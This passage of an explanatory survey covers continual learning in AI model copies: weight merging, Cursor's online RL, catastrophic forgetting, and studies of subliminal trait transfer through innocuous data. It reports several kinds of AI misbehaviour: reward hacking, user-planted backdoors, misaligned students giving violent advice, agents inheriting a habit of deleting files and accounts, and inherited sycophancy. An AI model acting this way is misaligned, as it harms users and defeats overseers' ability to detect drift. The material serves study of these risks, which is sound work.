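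Averaging the weights kept only 33% of the gains in Ma and colleagues' experiment. The specialists that Chang and colleagues merged were probably easier to combine, because two of the five had already trained on several domains. The document specialist alone averaged 68.4, which was higher than the merged model's average before distillation.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, went further and skipped the training altogether. A network's layers mostly multiply their inputs by tables of weights. For each layer, the method calculates the table whose outputs come closest to those of every specialist, on the inputs that specialist meets while reading its own answers. For a single weight, the calculation is a weighted average:

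combined change = Σ (specialist's change × its average squared input) / Σ (average squared input)

Suppose the mathematics specialist raised a weight by 4 and the code specialist lowered it by 2. If the average squared input to that weight is 9 in mathematics and 1 in code, the combined change is (4 × 9 − 2 × 1)/10, or 3.4. Task arithmetic would add the changes and get 2. The method gives the mathematics specialist's change more influence because the weight's inputs are larger in mathematics.

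On Olmo 3 7B, the combined model kept about 94% of each specialist's average gain in its own domain. Combining the specialists took a few GPU-hours for each one and used only 175 mathematics answers and 92 code answers. These answers had to be chosen carefully, because a few from the mathematics specialist repeated themselves until they hit the length limit and made up a large share of the tokens. When the researchers left them in, the combined model did no better on the 2025 AIME than one made by task arithmetic.

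Merging's low cost is attractive to a firm that resets often, but merging lacks a protection that distillation has. Distillation changes the master only through training on text and probabilities, whereas merging adds part of every weight change in a copy directly to the master. If one of those changes causes the customer-service copy to mislead people, filtering the copy's answers won't reliably keep that change out of the master. Starting from merged weights and then distilling has the same weakness.

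### How far this answers Hanson

Hanson doubted there would be an easy way to merge adapted copies. In the earlier example, the firm's specialists each scored 90 on their own work, while a compromise version scored 70 on everything. If the master started at 50 on all three jobs and MOPD kept 94% of each specialist's gain, the new master would score about 88 on everything. Hanson's doubt looks largely mistaken for skills of this kind, although the failed mathematics lessons show that the result depends a good deal on the method.

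The specialists in these experiments were much easier to merge than copies at work would be. Developers trained them in laboratories on tasks they had chosen and could mostly check automatically, and every prompt had a label showing which specialist should score it. The specialists had also usually stayed close to their shared checkpoint. Reinforcement learning had moved the Olmo specialists' weights by only about the smallest step that their number format can record. *Branch and Consolidate* notes that most MOPD research uses specialists like these, but it studies ones that have diverged much further.

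After six months of training at work, a copy could differ greatly from the master. Before combining the copies, the firm can check this by having the master write some answers and measuring how much the copy's token probabilities on those answers diverge from the master's. If the divergence is closer to 0.19 per token than to 0.04, it would be wise to fine-tune the master on some of the copy's answers first.

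Rare lessons, such as the fault in the nightly backups, may also be lost, because few training sets would include a prompt that leads the master to write about them. If a thousand copies have learned separately, some will have learned opposite rules, for example because two offices name files in conflicting ways. The label "coding" doesn't give the software enough information to choose between those copies.

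Hanson also doubted whether an operator can separate a copy's values from its skills, and MOPD is not designed to separate them. Reflection could send every safety prompt to an expert it had trained for safety. But the firm would send customer complaints to its customer-service copy, so if that copy has drifted, it would be the teacher on the prompts where it misbehaves.

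## Learning from copies at work

A laboratory specialist practises on problems whose answers its developers usually know, but a copy at work can rarely check its answers against correct ones. The imaginary firm's customer-service copy may learn only that a customer wrote "thanks" or stopped replying, and either can happen after a bad answer.

### What users' reactions can teach

A user's next message can supply some of the missing feedback, because a model often gives a better answer after reading a complaint about its first one. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies context distillation by showing the complaint only to the teacher, so the student learns to give the better answer the first time. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, models did better on standard tests of alignment and instruction following and lost none of their other abilities.

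But a complaint can be hard to interpret. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one reply may call for several changes that apply in different circumstances, or give no reliable basis for any lasting change. A client who tells the tax copy "shorter, please" probably wants shorter emails, not a shorter list of deductions, and the next client may want long emails.

Some users may also try to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel asks how a company that pools lessons from all its users would prevent this. An attacker can send the examples one at a time among millions of ordinary conversations, so they are harder to spot than in a single training file.

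Other users won't let a company train on their work. According to *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Those customers fear that a model trained on their methods would also help their competitors. The master therefore learns only from users who allow it, and their work may not be typical.

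### Cursor's live training

Cursor has published unusually detailed accounts of training on live work. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

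0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to suggest nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The training calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current model, so Cursor had to release each new version to users before it could take the next training step. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer bad ones to dismiss, because the model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

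For Composer, which handles longer coding jobs, the cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues train it on live sessions because they can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, but not the programmer using it. The feedback is so noisy that they need very large batches to make progress. Most users currently react to an edit within an hour. As jobs get longer, the company expects reactions to become rarer but more informative, because users will be judging finished work.

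Live training increases the risk of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions were examples. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes cheating harder to sustain, because real users complain, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. This protection works only for faults that users notice. If the coding copy writes a backup program that skips some files, its user may have no complaints until they need those files.

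### Catastrophic forgetting

Even good feedback can damage a model through catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys older abilities. This happens because the model uses the same weights for many tasks. An update that improves the tax copy's treatment of dividends also slightly changes its answers about everything else, and nothing in the tax data corrects the answers that get worse. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

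Developers often mix old training data with the new, but the amount of old data they need grows with the model's experience. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, a method called LoRA. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small corrections but won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

Recent research has focused on keeping the model close to where it started. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even when both reach the same score on the new task. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models' outputs on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71% in language models.

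The small network shows why the two methods differ. It had learned to recognise clothing and to sort handwritten digits into even and odd, and the researchers then trained it further on the digits alone. For an image of an even digit, any even number counted as a correct label. Reinforcement learning let the network keep the correct labels it already tended to give. Fine-tuning made it learn an arbitrary set of correct labels, and it forgot more about clothing. When the researchers instead fine-tuned it on the correct labels closest to its existing outputs, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. A firm that has only saved answers to train on can therefore limit forgetting if those answers are close to what the master would have written.

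Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) also attributed reduced forgetting to learning from the model's own current answers. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model wasn't enough, but having the model write new ones at the start of each pass through the data helped substantially. This takes less compute than generating fresh answers for every update.

These methods work poorly for skills the model lacks entirely, because it never produces a good attempt to learn from. For such cases, *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) has the model revise its failed answer using an expert's answer as a reference, and trains on the revision only if it passes a check.

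### Self-distillation from demonstrations

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) again use context distillation, this time to train a model from expert demonstrations. The teacher is given a demonstration as extra text, and the student writes its own answers instead of copying the demonstration directly. The paper compares this method with fine-tuning on the demonstrations and with the repair Thinking Machines used, in which the original model teaches the fine-tuned one on general prompts.

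| Qwen2.5-7B after training on science questions | Science score | Average on six older tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned on demonstrations | 66.2 | 53.4 |
| Fine-tuned, then taught by the original | 66.0 | 60.2 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 |

The model trained with self-distillation learned the most and lost only one point on the older tests, while the repair recovered just over half of what fine-tuning had lost. Self-distillation also let a single model learn three skills in succession and keep all of them. It used about 2.5 times as much compute as fine-tuning and took four times as long. It did worse than fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, which was not good enough at learning from the demonstrations in its context.

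The tax firm could use accountants' corrected returns as demonstrations. Customer conversations are less suitable because they are noisy, and the researchers leave such data to future work. They also noticed that students sometimes picked up the harmless, unintended habit of beginning answers with "Based on the text...", although only the teacher had seen a text.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, got much worse results from a related method, SDPO, in which the teacher receives feedback or solutions. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. SDPO led at first, scoring 56.4% in mathematics against 44.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning. By the end, the SDPO model's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, barely above where it started, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% before any training. The model trained by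 ordinary reinforcement learning finished above its starting level in every category.

Part of the trouble came from continually updating the teacher to follow the student, which can feed the student's errors back to it. In one such version, the score fell almost to zero. When the researchers trained on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only every ten steps raised the average score from 65.3% to 71.8%.

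### When forgetting passes to the next model

Resetting the copy and distilling what it learned doesn't necessarily undo the forgetting. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, then used on-policy distillation to teach each model's skill to a fresh copy of its starting checkpoint.

| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 31.3 | 51.4 |
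| Model trained by fine-tuning | 47.3 | 48.5 |
| Fresh copy taught by the fine-tuned model | 44.3 | 47.2 |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | 45.4 | 52.1 |
| Fresh copy taught by the model trained by reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 52.1 |

The copy taught by the fine-tuned model kept 81% of its teacher's gain in mathematics but lost more of its other abilities than the teacher had. With Qwen2.5-7B, the copy kept only 23% of the gain but 60% of the loss. In both cases, consolidation passed on an unwanted change more fully than the skill, though lost ability isn't the same as drift in a copy's goals.

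Xu and colleagues also found that forgetting correlated more consistently with changes in a model's predictions on unrelated tasks than with changes in its predictions on the new task. This is another reason to test a new master on unrelated work.

### Changing only a few weights

Forgetting might also be avoidable if each lesson changed only the weights it needed. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced part of a model with a memory layer, a pool of a million slots that the model consults a few at a time. To choose which slots to train, they calculate for each one

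score = (share of the new text's lookups that use the slot) × log((B + 1)/(b + 1))

where B is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and b is how many of those batches use the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that all of them use scores zero however often the new text uses it, because log(1001/1001) = 0. A slot that none of them use has its share multiplied by log 1001, or about 6.9. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots.

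The researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion weights a thousand facts, changing at most 500 slots at a time. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% when training could change every weight. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already trained models and also reports minimal forgetting. An operator could perhaps save the old contents of the changed slots and undo one lesson without resetting every weight. These tests mostly involved facts, though, and a skill such as repairing software may not fit into a few hundred slots.

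### What pooled experience is worth

If companies can control forgetting, every copy could benefit from what all the others learn. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel expects this to produce very rapid gains. One model would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once, and might become superintelligent without further advances in algorithms. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as people do. In *8 Predictions*, he adds that the company with the best model would attract the most demanding work, and that learning from this work would extend its lead.

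He also gives an economic reason to pool. Processors run a large model efficiently only when they handle many conversations at once with the same weights, and he estimates that one model needs more than 2,400. A single user with private weights might need over a hundred times as much compute for the same work. The imaginary firm would therefore pay extra to keep three different sets of weights unless each copy was very busy.

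The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied in his newsletter, Interconnects, that none of this requires models to learn as people do. He expects larger context windows, better retrieval and continued scaling to give results indistinguishable from learning on the job. Everything he had published in the newsletter came to an estimated 500,000 tokens, which already fit in some models' context windows.

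That is a good argument about one person's work, but it doesn't cover pooling what many copies learn. If a thousand copies each write 10,000 tokens of notes, they produce ten million tokens, and a copy can use only the notes it finds. In the banking tests, notes also closed only about half the gap between a weaker and a stronger model. Lambert's approach will probably work for facts and preferences, but it is less convincing for skills.

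Forethought argues that data shortages would slow very rapid AI progress without stopping it. If a thousand people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience of that job. This would be enough only if AI learned from examples as efficiently as people do, which Forethought expects automated AI research to achieve. Companies that refuse to share their data might let a model train on it if that model served only them, though Forethought accepts that learning would then be slower than with pooled data.

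Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that the gains may not come quickly, even when the data are available, if learning from few examples takes a lot of compute.

Each added copy may also contribute less than the one before, because copies doing similar work learn many of the same lessons. If one copy has a chance q of coming across a particular lesson in a month, the chance that at least one of n independent copies does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

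| Chance for one copy | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |

Ten copies are enough to find the common lessons, but a thousand copies are about a hundred times as likely to find the rarest ones. The value of a very large pool therefore depends on how much rare lessons are worth and whether training preserves them. Cursor's published gains for Composer are small. They come from one test of one model, but they don't suggest that pooling with present methods produces sudden improvements.

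### Releasing tested snapshots

A company could keep a continually learning model in-house and release frozen snapshots of it as often as it can test them thoroughly. Each snapshot would replace the last as the master. Users would benefit from recent learning, and the test results would remain accurate until the next release, apart from the effects of any notes the copies kept.

Cursor tests each Composer checkpoint and releases it only if the tests find no significant decline, but the five hours between checkpoints leave little time for difficult safety tests. If a thorough evaluation took three weeks, Cursor could produce about 100 more checkpoints in that time. Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one is also risky. If every release lowered a safety score by 0.01 points, a single comparison would probably miss the drop, but 800 releases would lower the score by 8 points. The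 company should also compare each checkpoint with a fixed early one.

Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. If models learned mainly from their users, a delay like that would give competitors four extra months of experience, so he expects companies to feel commercial pressure to release sooner. He also thinks monthly or quarterly government inspections would make more sense than a single check before release.

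Snapshots also don't protect the company from its own in-house model, which changes between tests and may do the company's most sensitive work, such as writing the code that trains its successor. The company would have to test that model regularly too, and be willing to restore an earlier checkpoint if it failed.

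## Experiments on traits passed through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that student models acquired traits from training data that had no visible connection with those traits, an effect they call subliminal learning. A firm that trains its master on a copy's work may therefore pass on a bad habit even after removing every answer in which the habit shows. Nature published the study in April 2026.

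### The owl experiment

The main experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give a model a trait. For example, they add a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it that it loves owls.
2. This teacher answers prompts with nothing but number sequences, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A filter discards any answer that breaks a strict format.
4. The researchers take the original model, without the owl prompt, and fine-tune it on the remaining numbers. This is the student.
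5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, after training, a student model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family named its teacher's favourite, such as the owl, more than 60% of the time. A control student whose teacher had no favourite gave the same answer 12% of the time. Both students trained only on numbers, so number training alone can't explain the difference.

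OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning that the original study used. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) therefore reran the experiment with the original code on models that anyone can download. Each teacher wrote 30,000 answers, and the researchers trained students on 10,000 of those that passed the filter, with five training runs for each animal. They confirmed the general finding.

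### Code, reasoning and misaligned teachers

Cloud and colleagues also had teacher models write computer code and step-by-step reasoning for mathematics problems. Traits passed through both, though *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect was strongest with numbers.

The researchers then used misaligned teachers. In one version, the teacher wrote number sequences, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers still produced harmful answers. In another, the teacher had been trained to write insecure code, as in Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment. It wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that led to correct answers and looked aligned. The student became misaligned, while control students taught by aligned models did not.

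The Live Science article *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from one such student's advice to a user who was fed up with her husband. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a student proposed ending suffering by "eliminating humanity".

The reasoning experiment closely resembles a soft reset. Removing wrong answers and openly harmful reasoning did not make this teacher's work safe to learn from.

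### Checks for leaked content

Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed hidden references to the traits, which would be the simplest explanation for the transfer. They prompted language models to classify the data and read many examples themselves. They also put examples into a model's context window, without training it on them, to see whether it could pick up the trait by reading. None of these methods reliably revealed the traits.

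Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences from a panda-loving teacher model and a control teacher. Given one sequence from each, it would identify the panda-loving teacher's about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. This is stronger evidence that the sequences are hard to tell apart than a person's failure to notice a difference, though a more powerful classifier might do better.

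In another control, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's answers. This kept the same numbers but removed the patterns in their order, and the student picked up much less of the trait. The student had therefore been learning mostly from those patterns, so banning particular numbers wouldn't have helped much. This doesn't hold for every model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small Pythia models random numbers that matched only how often a biased teacher used each one, and this preserved 40% to 92% of the effect.

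### Teachers and students with different starting points

Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano student but not those of a student based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. This suggests that the data didn't contain ordinary hints about owls, because any capable student should have been able to learn from those. Transfer also failed between most of the GPT models that Cloud and colleagues tried. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Each comparison used at least five runs, each with a different animal.

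The Nature version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, loosens the condition slightly, requiring base models that are the same "or behaviourally matched". Tang and colleagues later found some transfer between small models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or design, but it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students did, and the median gain was under one point.

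Cloud and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student saw no handwritten digits during training, whereas the one that Hinton and colleagues taught to recognise 3s had seen other digits. It learned to match only those teacher outputs that didn't stand for any digit, yet it could still classify digits afterwards. So subliminal learning also occurs outside language models, and it can pass on a skill as well as a preference. The researchers also proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared starting point matters.

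### How dependable the effect is

The strength of the effect varies widely. In the reproduction, Qwen students mentioned Donald Trump in 0.06% of answers after control training and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for him. But when the teacher's preference was for elephants, dogs or tigers, the Qwen students became less likely than the controls to name that animal. Preferences generally transferred less well through chess moves than through numbers, and Ministral 8B, a model from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect with either. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the effect on seven further kinds of task.

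Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA's rank determines how many added weights it trains. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when training could change every weight. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student model gave wolves as its answer about 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time with no system prompt, close to the original model's 9%.

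A reply on LessWrong, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, largely answers the point about LoRA. With a suitable learning rate and enough data, traits passed at every rank. They also passed when training could change every weight, though this took hundreds of thousands of examples. Varied examples helped more than repetition, and training 40 times on the same 10,000 examples never passed traits as strongly as training twice on about 26,000. A copy that has worked for six months could easily supply that much varied text.

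The point about the system prompt still stands, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a firm that tests its new master with one set of instructions and deploys it with another could miss a trait that appears only with the second. A firm can also miss a trait by testing too early. In one run described in the reply, the probability that the student gave to "cat" rose steadily while its answers hardly changed for a thousand training steps.

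### From owls to copies at work

Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed through unrelated data when the teacher and student shared a starting checkpoint, as a copy and the master it teaches do. In their owl experiment, the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions, so a copy with freshly restored weights might also pass on a trait if it has an odd folder of notes.

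The owl experiment is much less like real work in other respects. The researchers installed each trait on purpose, and a firm wouldn't consolidate a copy by having it write random numbers. The original study lists the simplicity of its traits as a limitation. Drift that a copy picks up at work may be weaker than an instruction to love owls, and a firm's data would contain useful lessons that compete with it. The experiments show that a drifted copy could change the master through harmless-looking data, but not how often this would happen.

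Several studies from 2026 used more realistic data. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), GPT-4.1 nano reworded 1,000 ordinary sentences, and another model discarded any rewording that changed the meaning. Students trained on rewordings from a teacher that favored dolphins chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The increase was still 18 points when every sentence insulted dolphins. For owls, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A trait can therefore pass through word choice alone, at least between identical models.

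### An agent that deletes things

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a potentially harmful habit, deleting files and accounts. They trained a teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right action. The teacher then wrote plans for safe jobs, such as reading files and producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion, even indirectly, and trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the rest.

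The student faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, which it could either delete or handle reversibly, for example by archiving it. A control student learned from a teacher trained on the same tasks with reversible actions. In a second test, the software carried out the agents' commands, and the agents could investigate before acting.

| Model | Chose a destructive action first (plan only) | Chose a destructive action first (commands carried out) | Destroyed something by the end |
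|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control student | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Learning from short, decisive plans made even the control student slightly more destructive, but most of the increase came from the teacher's habit. Three training runs of the same experiment gave very different rates in the planning test, at 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. A firm that consolidated once and got a result near 8.8% might conclude that its method was fairly safe. Students nearly always obeyed when a task explicitly forbade deletion, so the danger is greatest where nobody thought to write such a rule.

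### Correct answers to science questions

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used data even closer to what companies use for distillation. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, making one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of its goals and the other less willing. Both then answered ordinary questions, mostly in science and technology. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that every version of the teacher could answer. They used these to train students built on smaller, different base models, then tested how often each student would give up some of its objective to avoid a risk to people.

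| Version of the teacher | Teacher avoided harm | Qwen2.5-7B student | Granite-4.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 24.9% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| Harm-avoiding | 56.3% | 58.7% | 51.5% |
| Difference | 31.4 points | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |

The students reproduced 88% and 75% of the difference between their teachers, although none of the questions related to safety. These figures roughly correspond to retained drift. In the model of the reset interval, consolidation stopped being worthwhile at a level between the two.

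Ministral 8B also shifted in the expected direction here, although numbers and chess moves had hardly affected it. A model's resistance in the owl experiment therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance in general. But the effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and it didn't consistently change how often students complied with harmful requests. The students seem to have learned a particular way of weighing harm against results, which a standard test of refusals could easily miss.

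Where a trait reappears may depend on where the teacher showed it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that a student's misalignment matched its teacher's more closely by type of task than by subject. If the customer-service copy misleads people when it summarises their accounts, the new master might also write misleading summaries of tax returns.

### A trait that nobody installed

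In all these studies, researchers had given the teacher its trait on purpose. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a trait that released models already had, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. To measure it, they asked a model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, objected to each answer, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one.

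Researchers examined the training of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate checkpoints. One stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In nearly half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B.

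OLMo 3's sycophancy rate rose from 12% to 32% during this stage. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples showed a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in to a false correction. Training only on the pairs written by the two Qwen models brought the rate to 35%. Swapping the labels, so that training favored the small model's answers, reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

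This is the best evidence so far that a naturally acquired trait can pass through ordinary training data. Unlike in the owl experiment, however, the large and small models differ in many ways, so the student may have learned a generally more accommodating manner, with sycophancy as one result.

Plain fine-tuning on the preferred answers produced less than half the increase, as did drawing the preferred and rejected answers from a pool of 23 models. A firm that combines the work of many copies might therefore dilute a trait that only one of them has. Training the master with DPO on pairs in which a copy's answer is always preferred to the old master's would be riskier, because it would reward whatever distinguishes the copy from the master, including its drift.

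## Why hidden traits transfer and between which models

A student model that learns a preference for owls from a list of random-looking numbers must be learning from something other than facts about owls, because the list contains none. Cloud and colleagues partly explain this with a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights.

### The theorem

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far a model is from doing what its trainers want. Each gradient step changes every weight slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Suppose a teacher takes a small step of this kind towards some objective, and a student with the same starting weights then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. By the theorem, the student's step does not move it away from the teacher's objective, and usually moves it closer.

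A model with two weights, u and v, both starting at zero, shows why hidden traits transfer. The model's preference for owls is u + v, and a feature of the numbers it writes is u − 3v. The teacher is trained to raise its preference for owls towards 1, with the loss ½(u + v − 1)² and a step size of 0.1. The student is trained only to match the teacher's number feature, with half the squared difference as the loss and the same step size.

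| | u | v | Number feature, u − 3v | Liking for owls, u + v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher after one step | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Student after one step | −0.02 | 0.06 | −0.20 | 0.04 |

The student now matches the teacher's numbers and has gained a fifth of the teacher's liking for owls, even though the student's first weight moved in the opposite direction from the teacher's.

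To see that this isn't luck, write g = (1, 1) for the effect of each weight on the liking for owls, and h = (1, −3) for its effect on the numbers. The teacher's step changes its numbers in proportion to h·g, which is −2. When the student copies that change, its liking for owls changes in proportion to h·g again. The total is

0.1 × 0.1 × (h·g)² = 0.04

and a square can't be negative. It can be zero, for instance if the number feature were u − v, in which case the numbers would carry no trace of the owls.

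If the student is instead a different model whose liking for owls depends only on u, the same step lowers that liking to −0.02, because the two factors are no longer equal and their product can be positive or negative. In a real network, the starting weights determine how each output depends on each weight, so the theorem requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to the digit-recognising network, whose student learned only from outputs that stood for no digit. With many outputs, the square becomes a positive semi-definite matrix, the matrix equivalent of a number that is never negative. The paper's formula also explains why using more of these spare outputs transfers more skill, and why random noise works better as input than real images. Noise activates every part of the network, including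 the parts that matter for digits.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect, and it covers only the first step, after which the student's weights differ from the ones the proof assumes. It also concerns the teacher's objective as a whole, so a student could move towards what a tax copy learned in six months overall, even as one particular habit became weaker. The theorem applies to a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas the owl-loving teacher had the same weights as the student but a different instruction.

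### What happens over many steps

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested the digit network over about 300 steps and repeated the experiment 100 times. At each step, they compared the direction of weight change that would best imitate the teacher with the one that would best improve digit recognition.

The two directions agreed slightly on 78% of steps. The cosine of the angle between them averaged only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This was still enough to raise the student's accuracy to 55%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Accuracy ranged widely, from 26% to 76%.

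The researchers then removed the part of each training step that pointed towards better digit recognition. Accuracy stayed at 10%, while the student imitated its teacher just as well as before. This result is strong evidence that the small agreement causes the transfer, at least in this network. The method is less useful as a remedy, because the researchers needed labelled digits to know which part to remove, and a firm would likewise need examples of the trait it was trying to keep out. Holding the student's outputs close to their original values early in training only delayed the learning, and accuracy still reached 49%.

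### Linked tokens and points of divergence

For language models, researchers have proposed more specific mechanisms. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, summarise two of them.

Zur and colleagues proposed that some pairs of tokens are entangled, meaning that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. Making a model more likely to write "owl" made it more likely to write "087", and putting "087" in its prompt could make it favour owls. The suggested cause, as Nief and colleagues describe it, is that a model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than internal dimensions to score them with, so it can't adjust every token independently. A teacher model that favours owls would write "087" slightly more often, and a student model that learned to do the same would come to favour owls.

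But Schrodi and colleagues found that traits still passed when they left linked tokens out of the training data. They pointed instead to divergence tokens, the rare tokens where teachers with different traits would write different things. An owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher might agree on the first nine numbers in a list and differ on the tenth. When they excluded these tokens from training, most of the transfer disappeared. This shows which tokens carry most of the signal, but not how learning to write one number rather than another changes a student's favourite animal.

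### A single direction in the activations

The third proposal tries to explain that step. As a model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it talk about cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generates.

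The researchers measured the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with and without the instruction. They measured the student's as the average change that training had made. The two pointed in similar directions, and four interventions suggest that they cause the transfer:

- A teacher that kept its instruction but had its vector removed wrote numbers that taught students almost nothing about the trait.
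- A teacher with the vector and no instruction wrote numbers that did pass on the trait.
- Adding the student's vector to the original model gave it the trait without any training.
- Undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the trait.

This account also explains why training on numbers usually fails to transfer a trait to a different model. A steering vector has effects related to its meaning, such as mentions of cats, and arbitrary effects on everything else, such as which numbers come up. The filter removes the related effects but leaves the arbitrary ones. Those depend on the particular model, so the numbers aren't linked to cats in a student with different internal directions.

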